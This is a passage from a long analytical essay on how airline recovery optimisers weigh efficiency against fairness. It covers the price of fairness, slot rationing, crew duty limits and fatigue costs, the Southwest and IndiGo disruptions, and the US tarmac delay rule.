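The mathematics doesn't determine the right α. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) calls the notion of the right objective "fairly nebulous" and concentrates on efficiency and fairness. An airline can at least work out how much of one it would give up for the other.

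### The price of fairness

The same three researchers had introduced a measure of this in 2011. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total benefit that is lost by choosing a fair allocation:

$$\text{Price of fairness} = \frac{\text{largest total} - \text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{largest total}}$$

Suppose two flights have 100 free seats each after a day of cancellations. A hundred people need only the first flight, a hundred need only the second, and a hundred need both because they are connecting. Each completed trip counts as one unit of benefit, and the airline wants to be fair to the three groups.

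| Rule | First flight only | Second flight only | Connecting | Completed trips | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 67 | 67 | 33 | 167 | 17% |
| Worst-off group | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% |

A connecting passenger uses two seats to complete one trip, so an airline that maximises completed trips leaves all connecting passengers behind. Giving each group the same number of trips reduces the total number of completed trips by a quarter.

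The main result of 2011 limits how high this price can go. For *n* parties, it is at most

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Proportional fairness:}\quad & 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \\
\text{Worst-off rule:}\quad & 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}
\end{aligned}
$$

With three parties, the limits are about 18 and 25 per cent, so the example reaches the second limit exactly. The limits rise to 44 and 64 per cent with nine parties, and to 81 and 96 per cent with a hundred. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be far lower.

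The result assumes that no benefit is negative, that every party could obtain the same maximum if the others received nothing, and that the set of possible allocations is compact and convex. Convexity means that any blend of two possible allocations is also possible. This roughly holds when dividing a hundred seats, but not when deciding whether a single flight operates. The equal-maximum assumption fails when airlines differ in size. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) derives limits for unequal parties under both rules. For equal parties, *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) reports that the original limit for proportional fairness had been confirmed as the best possible only when *n* is a square number.

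These limits apply to lost benefits, not to added delay. In the case with 20 passengers, keeping the smaller flight raises total delay by 25 per cent, from 160 hours to 200. If only one person had booked that flight, the total would rise from 8 hours to 181, almost 23 times as much. An airline that wants to limit the hours of delay added by fairness would have to write that limit into its optimiser.

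### Sharing scarce slots between airlines

Fairness between airlines becomes an issue when bad weather cuts the number of aircraft that can land at an airport. In the United States, the FAA may then run a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports until their destination has room for them. The FAA divides the time covered by the programme into arrival slots and has to decide which airline gets each one.

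The FAA's basic rule is first scheduled, first served, also called ration by schedule. Flights receive slots in the order of their original scheduled arrival times. European practice is similar. *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Hoffman and Vossen, 2002) pairs this rule with compression, a procedure that reassigns slots airlines cannot use.

The rule was adopted partly for practical reasons. *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) explains that airlines used to withhold up-to-date information because they thought the system was unfair and feared helping their competitors. The FAA was therefore planning with old data. Rationing by the original schedule gave airlines a standard they had agreed on, and compression rewarded them for reporting cancellations.

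The rule also has an attractive mathematical property. Suppose an airport can accept one aircraft every 20 minutes and three flights are due 10 minutes apart:

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Ration by schedule | Delay | B and C swapped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 9:00 | 0 minutes | 9:00 | 0 minutes |
| B | 9:10 | 9:20 | 10 minutes | 9:40 | 30 minutes |
| C | 9:20 | 9:40 | 20 minutes | 9:20 | 0 minutes |
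| Total | | | 30 minutes | | 30 minutes |

The total is the same in both cases because the same three flights fill the same three slots. Vossen and colleagues show that ration by schedule achieves the lowest total delay. It also gives as few flights as possible the longest delay, then as few as possible the next longest, and so on, in strict order of priority. The only way to shorten one flight's delay is to give another flight a longer delay than the first one had. In this simple setting, where every flight counts equally, fairness does not increase total delay.

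Real programmes depart from the rule because some flights are exempt. The FAA can't hold an aircraft that is already in the air. It also tends to exempt flights from distant airports, because it would have to delay them hours before anyone knew whether the bad weather would arrive. The remaining flights take on the extra delay, so airlines with mostly short routes get more of it. In eight programmes at Boston in early 2001, exemptions added an average of 11.7 minutes of delay per flight for one major airline and 18.2 minutes for a smaller one.

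Vossen and colleagues propose counting an exempt flight's slot as part of its airline's share, so that an airline with many exemptions accepts more delay on its other flights. Their model compares each slot an airline receives with the one it would have received without any exemptions, and minimises the sum of the squared differences. If an airline would have had slot 12 but gets slot 15, that adds 9 to the sum. In tests on the same Boston programmes, the model substantially reduced the bias. The correction should add little total flight delay, because that total is almost fixed and the correction mainly moves delay between airlines.

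Fairness is harder to define across a network. A flight that passes through two congested areas may not be able to keep its place in both queues. A 2012 model by Barnhart and colleagues sets the longest delay each flight could fairly expect and counts only the minutes beyond it. If that threshold is 30 minutes, a 45-minute delay counts as 15. Montlaur and Delgado (2020), in *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, describe the model's balance of delay and fairness as promising.

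Bertsimas and Gupta (2016), in *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, instead count reversals, in which one flight arrives before another that should have preceded it, and measure overtaking, the time between the two arrivals. Swapping flights B and C above causes one reversal and 20 minutes of overtaking. In their tests on six days of national data, greater fairness now came with some loss of efficiency. The model took less than 30 minutes to solve for up to 25 airports. A second stage lets airlines exchange slots, which can recover some efficiency if both sides gain.

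### Equal airlines, unequal passengers

None of these rules uses the number of passengers on a flight. Suppose flight B has 50 passengers and flight C has 200. Under ration by schedule, which treats the two flights equally, passengers lose a total of 50 × 10 + 200 × 20 = 4,500 minutes. If the flights swapped slots, the total would be 50 × 30 = 1,500 minutes, a third as much.

If one airline operates both flights, it can make the swap itself. If competitors operate them, flight B's airline has no reason to give up its slot without something in return. The 50 people on flight B could also object, since their delay would rise from 10 minutes to 30 to reduce the delay of a larger aircraft.

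Measuring fairness by airline can still ignore aircraft size. Vossen and colleagues discuss giving each airline slots in proportion to its number of scheduled flights. This would help an airline whose flights are due late in a long programme, when delays may be too long for the flights to be worth operating. But an airline with 50-seat aircraft would receive as many slots per flight as one with 200-seat aircraft.

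Montlaur and Delgado describe two equity measures from a 2010 work by Manley and Sherry, one for airlines and one for passengers. The airline measure divides an airline's share of all delay by its share of flights. The passenger measure groups people by the type of airport they come from and divides each group's share of passenger delay by its share of passengers. Both take the negative logarithm of the result, so a score of zero means perfect equity. An airline with a quarter of the flights and a quarter of the delay scores zero on the airline measure, even if nearly all its delay falls on people from small airports.

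Montlaur and Delgado compare flight and passenger objectives using simulated traffic at Paris Charles de Gaulle. The flight objectives are total delay and deviation from ration by schedule. The passenger objectives cover the same things for passengers, including the wait for another flight after a missed connection. In some cases, the optimiser could help flights or passengers without making the other group worse off. Passengers' results were more sensitive to how it assigned the delay, so Montlaur and Delgado recommend taking passengers into account.

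This finding is useful, though the test covers one airport and assumes capacity is known in advance. The passenger fairness measure also uses ration by schedule as its baseline. If that rule already treats passengers on some flights badly, a plan that reproduces its results exactly will count as perfectly fair. A more practical obstacle is that the authorities assigning slots often lack data on passengers and their connections.

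*Central authority controlled ATFM* models a system in which one authority makes all the decisions, including rerouting and diversion. It measures fairness between flights and between airlines. The authority would take over choices airlines now make using their own weights, so passengers would have more reason to ask for a fairness measure of their own.

### Which communities lose flights

People who use small airports have particular reason to worry about totals. *Airline Passenger Protections* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found higher rates of delay and cancellation at airports in rural communities than in larger ones. Private data on about 98 per cent of flights showed a wider gap than the official statistics, which covered only the largest airlines, with about 70 per cent of scheduled flights. The transport department had left out smaller airlines to avoid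 burdening them.

Local weather or a lack of spare aircraft could explain some of the gap, so these figures do not prove that airlines sacrifice small communities to protect large ones. But GAO explains that many regional airlines operate flights that a larger airline sells and can decide to cancel. The larger airline can therefore cancel a partner's small flight to keep one of its own large flights on time.

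Minimising a weighted total will often mean cancelling a small flight, because it has few passengers and adds little to the total even if each of them waits a long time. The wait is often long, as the 2007 US figures for routes with few daily flights showed.

The effect accumulates if the optimiser ignores earlier disruptions. Suppose the invented example, in the version with 20 passengers on the smaller flight, happens ten times in a year with the same travellers. Minimising the total delay means cancelling the small flight every time. Each of its 20 passengers loses 80 hours over the year, and the other 180 lose none. If the airline alternates between the two plans, the 20 lose 45 hours each and the 180 lose 5 hours each. The total rises by 12.5 per cent, from 1,600 hours to 1,800. To alternate, the airline would need a record of past disruptions and a weight that rises when passengers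 on the same route are repeatedly delayed.

Airlines had to make such choices in November 2025, when the FAA ordered them to cut flights at 40 busy airports during a US federal shutdown that left air traffic controllers working unpaid. The cuts began at 4 per cent and rose to 6 per cent. The FAA had planned to reach 10 per cent but eased the cuts and then lifted the order after the shutdown ended. Airlines largely chose which flights to drop. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, told staff that the airline would protect long-haul international flights and flights between its hubs, and would instead cut regional flights and other domestic routes that did not link two hubs.

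A quota measured in flights encourages this choice, because a 50-seat aircraft counts as much towards it as a 300-seat one. United's plan may well have disrupted fewer people than an equal cut across all routes, but it also directed the losses towards places with fewer alternatives. Kirby's message described what United intended to do, so it does not establish which towns lost the most service.

Software that helps manage airspace raises the same issue on a larger scale. In November 2026, after a nationwide ground stop led to speculation about AI, WSOC TV's *Expert shuts down concerns about airports using AI following recent airline issues* (2026) reported that AI had played no part in the stop. It describes the AI in use at Charlotte's airport as mainly a planning tool that charts routes and considers weather, timing and congestion, with no direct control over aircraft. This description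 does not specify what the tool minimises. A tool that reduces total flight delay could affect Charlotte's connecting passengers, and the small towns that depend on its flights, very differently from one that limits the longest passenger delays.

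## Crews: legal limits, pay and fatigue

Crews also lose time in a disruption. In most recovery optimisers, an hour of passenger delay usually adds a cost to the objective function, while an extra hour of crew work adds at most the crew's pay. Once the crew reaches a legal limit, the optimiser has to find another plan.

### A limit and a weight

In the invented example, the delay plan keeps ten crew members at work 3 hours longer than scheduled. Suppose their duty limit is 13 hours. The table shows how this limit affects the plan for different scheduled duty lengths.

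| Planned day | Day under the delay plan | Effect of the duty limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9 hours | None |
| 9 hours | 12 hours | None |
| 9.9 hours | 12.9 hours | None |
| 10.5 hours | 13.5 hours | The optimiser may not use the plan |

A constraint is equivalent to a penalty that jumps from nothing to infinity. If *h* is the length of a crew member's day and *L* is the limit, the penalty is:

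$$
\phi(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \le L \\ \infty & \text{if } h > L \end{cases}
$$

A weight of *c* euros per extra crew-hour adds a cost from the first extra hour but never rules a plan out. The delay plan then costs 30*c* euros more in every row of the table, and the airline can still choose it in the last row if passengers gain enough.

Several legal limits apply to a crew's hours at once. *Aircraft and Crew Recovery* (Nikolajević, 2021), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists the main US rules for pilots. An airline may schedule a duty period of 9 to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. It may schedule at most 60 duty hours in any 7 days and 190 in any 28. Pilots must have 10 hours of rest between duties and 30 consecutive hours of rest in any 7 days.

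Guo (2005), in *Decision Support Systems for Airline Crew Recovery*, distinguishes hard rules, which an airline may never break, from soft rules, which it may break in documented circumstances. In one of Guo's examples, a crew member may fly up to 14 hours between rests, instead of the usual maximum of 10, in return for an extra day off the next day. This compensates the crew member with rest, which is closer to what they lost than overtime pay would be.

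The KLM method in effect enforces duty limits with a weight, a penalty for breaking them that rises during the search. De Bruin and colleagues report that the combined search for aircraft and pilots found a workable schedule in every test. A simple routine that only delayed or cancelled flights did so in 64 per cent of the tests with late flights and 43 per cent of those with a missing aircraft or crew. Letting the program break the rules temporarily can therefore help it find a legal plan, as long as someone checks the final schedule.

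### The shadow price of a crew's time

Suppose an airline faces the invented choice twenty times in one day, with passengers' time valued at 40 euros an hour and no weight on crew time. Each delay plan improves the objective by 3,600 euros and uses 30 extra crew-hours. If a union agreement caps extra work at 300 crew-hours that day, the airline can use only ten delay plans and must cancel a flight in the other ten cases.

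Raising the cap by 30 hours would allow one more delay plan, so each extra hour is worth 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 euros. This is the cap's shadow price, and it equals the crew weight at which the two plans tied earlier.

If a weight replaced the cap, the airline would use all twenty delay plans and 600 extra crew-hours at 110 euros an hour, but none at 130 euros. Real choices differ from one another, so the extra hours would fall more gradually as the weight rose. But a weight would still fix the price of extra crew work and let the amount vary, whereas a cap does the reverse.

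A limit on each person's working day is harder to price. If the ten crew members were planned to work 9 hours and their limit was 11.5, the airline could not use the delay plan. Raising the limit by one minute would be worth nothing, but raising it by 30 minutes would allow the plan and be worth 3,600 euros. Solvers usually calculate shadow prices from a simplified problem that allows fractions of flights, so a shadow price can be a poor guide to the effect of a small change.

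The MIT model minimises the number of disrupted passengers, so a shadow price of 12 would mean that relaxing the constraint on a crew's planned sequence of flights reduces that number by about 12. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, users can omit such constraints when a flight is the crew's last of the day or a reserve crew is available.

The model leaves out any departure time that would make a crew exceed the legal maximum working day, so that limit has no shadow price. Users therefore can't tell from the model how many passengers would benefit from breaking the law.

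A high shadow price is a good reason to look for another crew, but it does little to justify making the same crew work longer. The price measures only what the objective counts, which in the MIT model is disrupted passengers. It therefore reflects the benefit of relaxing the limit but leaves out the crew's tiredness and any added risk of an accident.

The shadow price of a duty limit also depends on the airline's staffing. Duty limits will be expensive on every bad day for an airline with few reserves, but may cost nothing for one with plenty. If regulators relaxed limits wherever the shadow price was high, they would reward airlines for hiring too few people. A shadow price that stays high for months is better evidence of too few crews than of limits that are too strict.

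### What crew recovery models minimise

Guo's objective for crew recovery has three main costs: calling in reserve or standby crews, moving crews between airports, and putting them up in hotels. It also includes a penalty for changing crews' schedules, partly to spare them inconvenience. An airline can measure that inconvenience by counting the people affected, the changes to their schedules over the coming days, or the notifications it sends.

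Guo also interviewed Lufthansa managers and crew coordinators about how they did this work by hand. They usually finished within 45 minutes. They preferred crews who were already stranded somewhere, because using them cost the airline nothing extra, and tried to avoid calling reserves. Delays and cancellations were normally the last resort. A stranded crew may well be rested and glad to fly home, but this rule would favour them even after ten hours in a terminal.

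Nikolajević gives a complete formula. In simplified form, the model minimises

$$Z = P + D + G + K + aN + bE + cF$$

*P* is the cost of the crews operating flights, *D* the cost of flying crews as passengers, *G* the cost of their time on the ground and *K* the cost of cancelling flights. *N* is the number of flights with a different crew from the one planned, *E* is the number of crews who finish in the wrong place, and *F* is the number who fly for longer than scheduled; *a*, *b* and *c* are penalties.

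Unlike most duty limits, the last term adds a penalty before a crew reaches the maximum the model allows. However, the penalty is fixed for each crew, so once a crew has exceeded its scheduled flying time by ten minutes, the optimiser can use the rest of the permitted extension without further penalty. The term also counts only time in the air, not hours of waiting between flights.

Nikolajević tested the method on disruptions in Delta Air Lines' US network in February 2015. A machine-learning program first picked the crews most likely to be useful, and the solver then considered only those. The solver found the best crew plan in 89 per cent of the non-trivial cases and took 27 seconds on average. The crew schedules were artificial, because airlines keep the real ones confidential. Artificial schedules are reasonable for testing speed, but they give little indication of how tired Delta's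 pilots would have been.

The cost formula in the 2025 KLM model covers aircraft and passengers but has no separate term for pilots' pay, hotels or fatigue, so rest and duty rules are the pilots' main protection.

De Bruin and colleagues also tried a penalty for every change to an aircraft or crew assignment. It greatly reduced the number of changes but raised the total cost, a trade-off they suggest may be worthwhile. The penalty makes crews' schedules more predictable, but it could also keep a tired pilot on a late flight, since bringing in a rested one would count as a change.

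### When waiting costs the airline little

If an optimiser's objective counts crews through their pay, their contract determines how much weight they get. According to Guo, US airlines pay crews by the minutes of "pay-and-credit" they accumulate, while European airlines usually pay a monthly salary that covers a set number of flying hours, and pay extra beyond that. An optimiser that minimises pay will therefore prefer a European pilot who has not yet reached the set hours. This may spread the work more evenly, although the airline's aim is to save money.

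The incentive is less helpful when crews earn little or nothing on the ground. Suppose an airline can either have four flight attendants wait 3 hours for a late aircraft or bring in reserves for 300 euros. The attendants earn 40 euros per hour of flying.

| Pay while waiting | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 euros | Wait |
| Half rate for the first hour only | 80 euros | Wait |
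| Half rate throughout | 240 euros | Wait |
| Full rate throughout | 480 euros | Call reserves |

The wait is equally long for the attendants in every row. Their contract decides whether the airline has a reason to shorten it.

Unpaid work on the ground was a central issue when Air Canada's flight attendants went on strike for about three days in August 2025. The settlement introduced ground pay at half the hourly rate, for 60 minutes on narrow-body aircraft and 70 minutes on wide-bodies. The attendants clearly gained from this, but the payment does not increase with the length of a delay. Unless other clauses cover the rest of the wait, the airline still pays them nothing for a third hour on the ground.

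Cabin crews' ground pay affects an optimiser's schedule only if the software includes those crews. The KLM model and Guo's thesis cover only pilots. Nikolajević explains that researchers often concentrate on pilots because cabin crews are easier to find and have looser rules. A pilots-only model assigns no cost to an attendant's wait, even when the contract requires the airline to pay for it.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

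Southwest's 2022 holiday disruption began when a winter storm hit its operations in Denver and Chicago. Fortune (2023) reports that it grew because the airline could not reschedule its crews fast enough. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million people.

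Southwest identified three causes, according to a news story reposted by the Ohio Chamber (2023). It had not prepared well enough for severe weather, it could not reshuffle aircraft and crews as quickly as it needed to, and its teams did not communicate well. The reported cost to the airline was about 1.2 billion dollars.

None of these causes concerns the weights. An optimiser needs data on where crews are and how long they have worked, and it must finish before the situation changes again. If either condition fails, giving passengers' time a higher value will not help. Southwest already had a strong financial reason to avoid a collapse that lost it 1.2 billion dollars, so it is hard to blame an objective that counted passengers too little. The airline may have undervalued spare capacity and better software in the years before, but that was an investment decision.

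The department fined Southwest 140 million dollars for late refunds, missing or inaccurate flight notifications and inadequate customer service. The fine was 30 times the department's previous record for a consumer-protection case. The department had also been investigating whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic, but closed that inquiry without a finding. The penalty is therefore not an official judgement on the crew software. Fortune reported that Southwest disputed many of the findings and said it had settled to end the matter.

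Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty in cash to the US Treasury. The department credited $33 million for loyalty points that Southwest had already given to passengers, and another $72 million for a promise of $90 million in vouchers over three years. Passengers who arrive at least three hours late for a reason within Southwest's control receive $75 each.

These vouchers could influence later recovery decisions, but perhaps only weakly. If Southwest must provide $30 million worth a year, one more late passenger may add nothing to its costs until it has provided that much.

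By December 2025, Southwest had paid 24 million dollars of its penalty and still owed 11 million. That month, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) cancelled the last payment in recognition of 112.4 million dollars the airline had invested in its control centre, including optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. Southwest had risen from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed.

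The department attributes the improvement to the investment. That is plausible, but Southwest spent more than a billion dollars on its operations in total, so other spending may have contributed, and a ranking also depends on how rivals perform. Both measures count flights, so an airline could improve on both by working its crews closer to their limits. The order does not report whether crews' hours changed.

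### IndiGo, December 2025

India introduced stricter rest and duty rules in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. The government told Parliament that the reforms were essential for passenger safety and that IndiGo, the country's largest airline, had assured it of full compliance. From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026).

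The aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), temporarily exempted IndiGo from some of the new limits on night duty. It also cut the airline's schedule by 10 per cent until March and sent inspectors to review its crew management, as Rediff's *DGCA Moves In As IndiGo Turbulence Continues* (2025) reports. The exemption let crews work beyond those night-duty limits. The smaller schedule reduced the crew-hours IndiGo needed without making anyone work longer, but passengers lost flights.

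ANI's *DGCA imposes Rs 22.20 crore penalty on IndiGo* (2026) lists the causes found by an official inquiry: excessive optimisation of operations, poor preparation for the rules, deficient software support and weak management. Business Today (2026) reports that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods, with very little margin for recovery. The regulator had earlier found that the airline could not forecast how many crews would be available, according to The Week's *IndiGo's operational failure prompts DGCA to form new 4-member panel* (2025).

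The objective seems to have mattered more at IndiGo than at Southwest, mainly in planning rosters months ahead rather than in repairing them on the day. An airline that treats every legal hour as free will tend to plan its crews close to the limit. If pilots work 12-hour days under a 13-hour limit and the limit falls to 11, every roster becomes illegal at once, whereas 10-hour days would still be legal. The inquiry's description fits this pattern well, although the published findings do not include the formula IndiGo's software used.

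| Possible cause | Southwest, 2022 | IndiGo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No official finding | Rosters designed to maximise duty periods |
| Staffing | Not among the airline's three causes | Too little margin for recovery |
| Data | Poor communication between teams | Could not forecast crew availability |
| Software | Too slow at reshuffling aircraft and crews | Deficient support |
| Preparation | Not ready for severe weather | Not ready for the new rules |

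The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees in January 2026. It also demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it will release as the airline makes reforms. These include better staffing plans and management of fatigue risk, according to The Tribune. In its stock-exchange filing *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026), IndiGo's parent company, InterGlobe Aviation, lists warnings to several managers and an instruction to remove the head of the control centre from operational duties.

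The regulator imposed 204 million rupees, most of the fine, for 68 days of non-compliance with the new rules, from 5 December to 10 February. IndiGo had asked for until 10 February to comply, according to Deccan Chronicle. The regulator issued its orders on 17 January, so it charged the airline for more than three weeks of non-compliance that had not happened yet.

For those weeks, the rule worked more like a cost to be weighed than a limit that had to be met. The fine came to 3 million rupees a day. IndiGo was operating about 1,900 flights a day in December, so this was roughly 1,600 rupees a flight, less than the price of a typical ticket. Outlook Business reports that the aviation consultant Mark Martin thought the regulator had let IndiGo "off the hook easily". The cancelled flights, the reduced schedule and the chief executive's departure gave the airline much stronger reasons to avoid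 a repeat than this small fine did.

In July 2026, IndiGo offered further commitments to India's competition authority, which was investigating whether the airline had abused its dominant position. IANS's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026) reports that IndiGo would convene a crisis group within 15 minutes of a large-scale disruption, defined as one affecting more than 30 per cent of the day's planned capacity. That might speed up decisions, but it would not increase the number of rested pilots available.

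### Should fatigue count below the limit?

Airlines and pilots' unions disagreed about what the IndiGo crisis showed. Rahul Bhatia, the airline's co-founder, has said the new duty rules may make Indian airlines less competitive, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). Indian pilots' groups blamed lean staffing and objected to the exemptions on safety grounds. Bhatia is right that stricter rules raise costs, which matters more if foreign rivals have looser ones. But the airline had months to prepare for the second phase, so the crisis is weak evidence that the rules were unworkable.

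There are good reasons to keep rest as a constraint. If the optimiser only gives it a weight, the delay to enough passengers can always outweigh it. Suppose 300 people will wait 12 hours unless ten crew members each work 4 hours past their limit. At 40 euros an hour, the passengers' time is worth 144,000 euros. The crew weight would have to exceed 3,600 euros an hour to prevent the flight from leaving, and would have to be higher still if the airline counted its own savings. A full aircraft doesn't make the crew any less tired, and an accident would harm more people.

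A limit is also easier to enforce. An inspector can compare a pilot's hours with the law, and a pilot can refuse a duty that exceeds it. Neither can easily check whether the software gives fatigue enough weight. A common limit also prevents airlines from competing by working their crews longer.

The airline can still count fatigue below the legal limit. Suppose it adds a cost of 10(*h* − 8)² euros for each crew member whose day lasts *h* hours, where *h* is more than 8. The numbers are invented, but the squared term reflects the idea that later hours are harder. With passengers' time valued at 30 euros an hour, the cancel plan costs 20,400 euros in total. The table compares this with the delay plan for two crews, both within the 13-hour limit.

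| | Rested crew | Tired crew |
|---|---|---|
| Day before and after the change | 6 to 9 hours | 9 to 12 hours |
| Added fatigue cost per person | 10 euros | 150 euros |
| Added fatigue cost for ten people | 100 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Total for the delay plan | 19,300 euros | 20,700 euros |
| Plan chosen | Delay | Cancel |

Both crews work 3 extra hours, so neither a duty limit alone nor a constant weight can distinguish them. With the rising cost, the airline would pay up to 1,400 euros more to use the rested crew. If neither crew were rested, it would cancel the flight.

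Hours are a crude measure of fatigue, but giving extra hours zero weight is not a better estimate of their burden on crews. A 10-hour day that starts at 3 am may be worse than a 12-hour day that starts at 9 am, and a formula based on hours doesn't account for who slept badly. An airline could also choose a tiny weight and advertise that its software takes account of fatigue. These are reasons to test the weight and keep the legal limit.

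Some crew members would welcome a longer day for more money, and adding a fatigue cost to the optimiser might take that work away from them. An airline could instead ask for volunteers and raise the payment until enough people accept. The payment would give some evidence of what the extra hours are worth to the crew, but it would not include the risk to passengers. Tired people can also misjudge how tired they are, so the airline would still need a limit on hours that no payment can override.

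## United States rules: the tarmac limit and the on-time statistic

United States law also limits how long passengers can be delayed, but only while they are on board an aircraft on the ground. Regulators enforce the limit with fines, so an airline can treat it as a constraint or as one more cost to weigh against the others.

### The three-hour rule

The rule grew out of a few notorious cases. In *Tarmac Delay Policies*, Yan, Vaze and colleagues describe a February 2007 snowstorm that kept some passengers at New York's John F. Kennedy airport on their aircraft for up to seven hours, often without food. The aircraft had left their gates and could not get back.

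From 29 April 2010, airlines had to give passengers on a domestic flight a chance to get off within three hours of the doors closing or the plane landing. They also had to provide working toilets, and food and water within two hours. The limit does not apply if the pilot judges that a return would be unsafe or air traffic controllers decide that it would seriously disrupt the airport. A four-hour limit for international flights followed in 2011. Under a 2016 law, a departing aircraft only has to have begun its return by the deadline, a change Yan and colleagues also recommended.

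In 2010 the maximum fine was $27,500 per violation. The law did not define a violation, but GAO found that airlines were planning for a fine of that size for every passenger on board, which would come to several million dollars for a full flight.

### How a fine enters the calculation

An airline that treats the limit as a cost can add an expected fine to its objective:

$$\text{Expected fine} = q \times r \times F \times n$$

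Here *q* is the chance that the flight exceeds the limit, *r* is the chance that the regulator then imposes a fine, *F* is the fine per passenger and *n* is the number of passengers. This differs from a weight on passengers' time because a wait of 2 hours 50 minutes incurs no fine, while another 11 minutes could cost the airline millions. The airline can also remove the risk of a fine by cancelling the flight.

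Suppose the invented airline values passengers' time at 40 euros an hour and puts no weight on crew time, which makes the delay plan 3,600 euros better than the cancel plan. Suppose also that the larger flight, with 180 passengers, has a small chance of being stuck in the take-off queue for more than three hours. The table shows how high that chance must be for the airline to switch to the cancel plan, assuming that every violation leads to a fine and that a dollar is worth a euro.

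| Fine per passenger | Fine for the flight | Chance at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|
| 704 dollars | 127,000 dollars | 1 in 35 |
| 27,500 dollars | 4.95 million dollars | 1 in 1,375 |
| 75,000 dollars | 13.5 million dollars | 1 in 3,750 |

The lowest figure comes from a real case. The journalist Koenig reports that the department fined American Airlines 4.1 million dollars, a record for tarmac delays, over 43 flights with 5,821 passengers between 2018 and 2021. That is about 704 dollars per passenger, and the department credited American with half of it for compensation the airline had already paid. The highest figure is the maximum fine per violation since May 2024.

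An airline that expects the 2010 maximum fine will therefore cancel a flight at about one-fortieth of the risk that would lead an airline expecting a fine like American's to cancel.

### Long waits nearly disappeared

Between 2006 and 2008, an average of 1,408 flights a year waited three hours or more before taking off. Between 2011 and 2013, about 6 a year did. Yan and colleagues, who made this comparison, note that airlines also scheduled 14 per cent fewer flights in the later period, but that can explain very little of the fall. From 2009 to 2013, the count fell from 604 to 11, though the number of scheduled flights was almost the same in both years.

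These figures leave out waits after landing and flights that returned to the gate and never took off. A broader official count, in a press release carried by AviationPros, shows 868 domestic tarmac delays of more than three hours in 2009, 84 in 2013 and 30 in 2014. The 2013 total was more than double the 41 recorded in 2012, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2014), the transport department's internal watchdog. But long waits fell overall by at least 90 per cent on either count.

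Airlines achieved this partly by deciding sooner. They told GAO that they now began discussing what to do after about an hour on the tarmac. By two hours, pilots were carrying out a plan to take off or go back. Some flights that went back never left again, because the crew had reached its duty limit or no gate was available. Airlines also cancelled more flights before boarding when long waits looked likely. One airline put its increase at 10 per cent.

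### More cancellations at first

GAO tested these accounts by comparing May to September 2009 with the same months in 2010. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The models adjusted for weather, congestion, type of airline, route length and time of day, among other things.

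| Stage at cancellation | Cancelled, 2009 | Cancelled, 2010 | Adjusted odds, 2010 relative to 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the gate | 27,161 | 31,985 | 1.24 |
| Up to 1 hour on the tarmac | 824 | 926 | 1.31 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 259 | 396 | 2.14 |
| 2 to 3 hours | 148 | 218 | 3.59 |

GAO's summary gives the last figure as 359 per cent, and Yan and colleagues repeat it as "359% more likely", but the odds were 3.59 times as high, an increase of 259 per cent. The unadjusted share of these flights that airlines cancelled rose from 6.2 to 17.3 per cent.

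The largest ratio applies to the fewest flights. Airlines cancelled 70 more flights after two to three hours on the tarmac, but 4,824 more at the gate. If the rule caused even a modest share of the extra gate cancellations, those affected far more passengers than the extra tarmac cancellations did. However, GAO's evidence about the rule's effect is fairly weak because its models use the year as a stand-in for the rule. Any other change between the two summers that the models did not adjust for would look like an effect of the rule.

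The department disagreed that the rule had done much to increase cancellations. In 2011 it reported that airlines had cancelled only six more flights after two hours on the tarmac than in the previous year. GAO replied that the number of flights waiting that long had more than halved, so the cancellation rate among them had risen. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *News Digest DOT 09-14* (January 2014) announced a commissioned study that found "relatively little impact" on cancellations.

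The department's Inspector General later judged that study unreliable. The study attributed cancellations to the rule only if the aircraft had already spent at least two hours on the tarmac, so it missed any flight that an airline cancelled early to avoid such a wait. It also did not account for weather or congestion.

Fukui and Nagata (2014), in *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule*, used data on individual airlines from May 2008 to April 2012 and concluded that investigations mattered more than the rule's mere existence. After the department investigated an airline, that airline cancelled more flights and held more flights at the gate, and the effect lasted for at least two years. They estimate that these precautionary cancellations affected about 308,900 passengers in 2011, a small share of US air travellers but about twice the number who had sat through long tarmac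 waits before take-off in 2007.

### Three minutes of delay for each minute saved

Cancellation counts do not measure how much time passengers lost, so Yan and colleagues simulated the rule's effect on the actual flights of 2007. They cancelled every flight that had waited three hours or more to take off, which affected 156,470 passengers. They then moved later flights into the vacant take-off slots where possible and estimated everyone's delay with the Passenger Delay Calculator.

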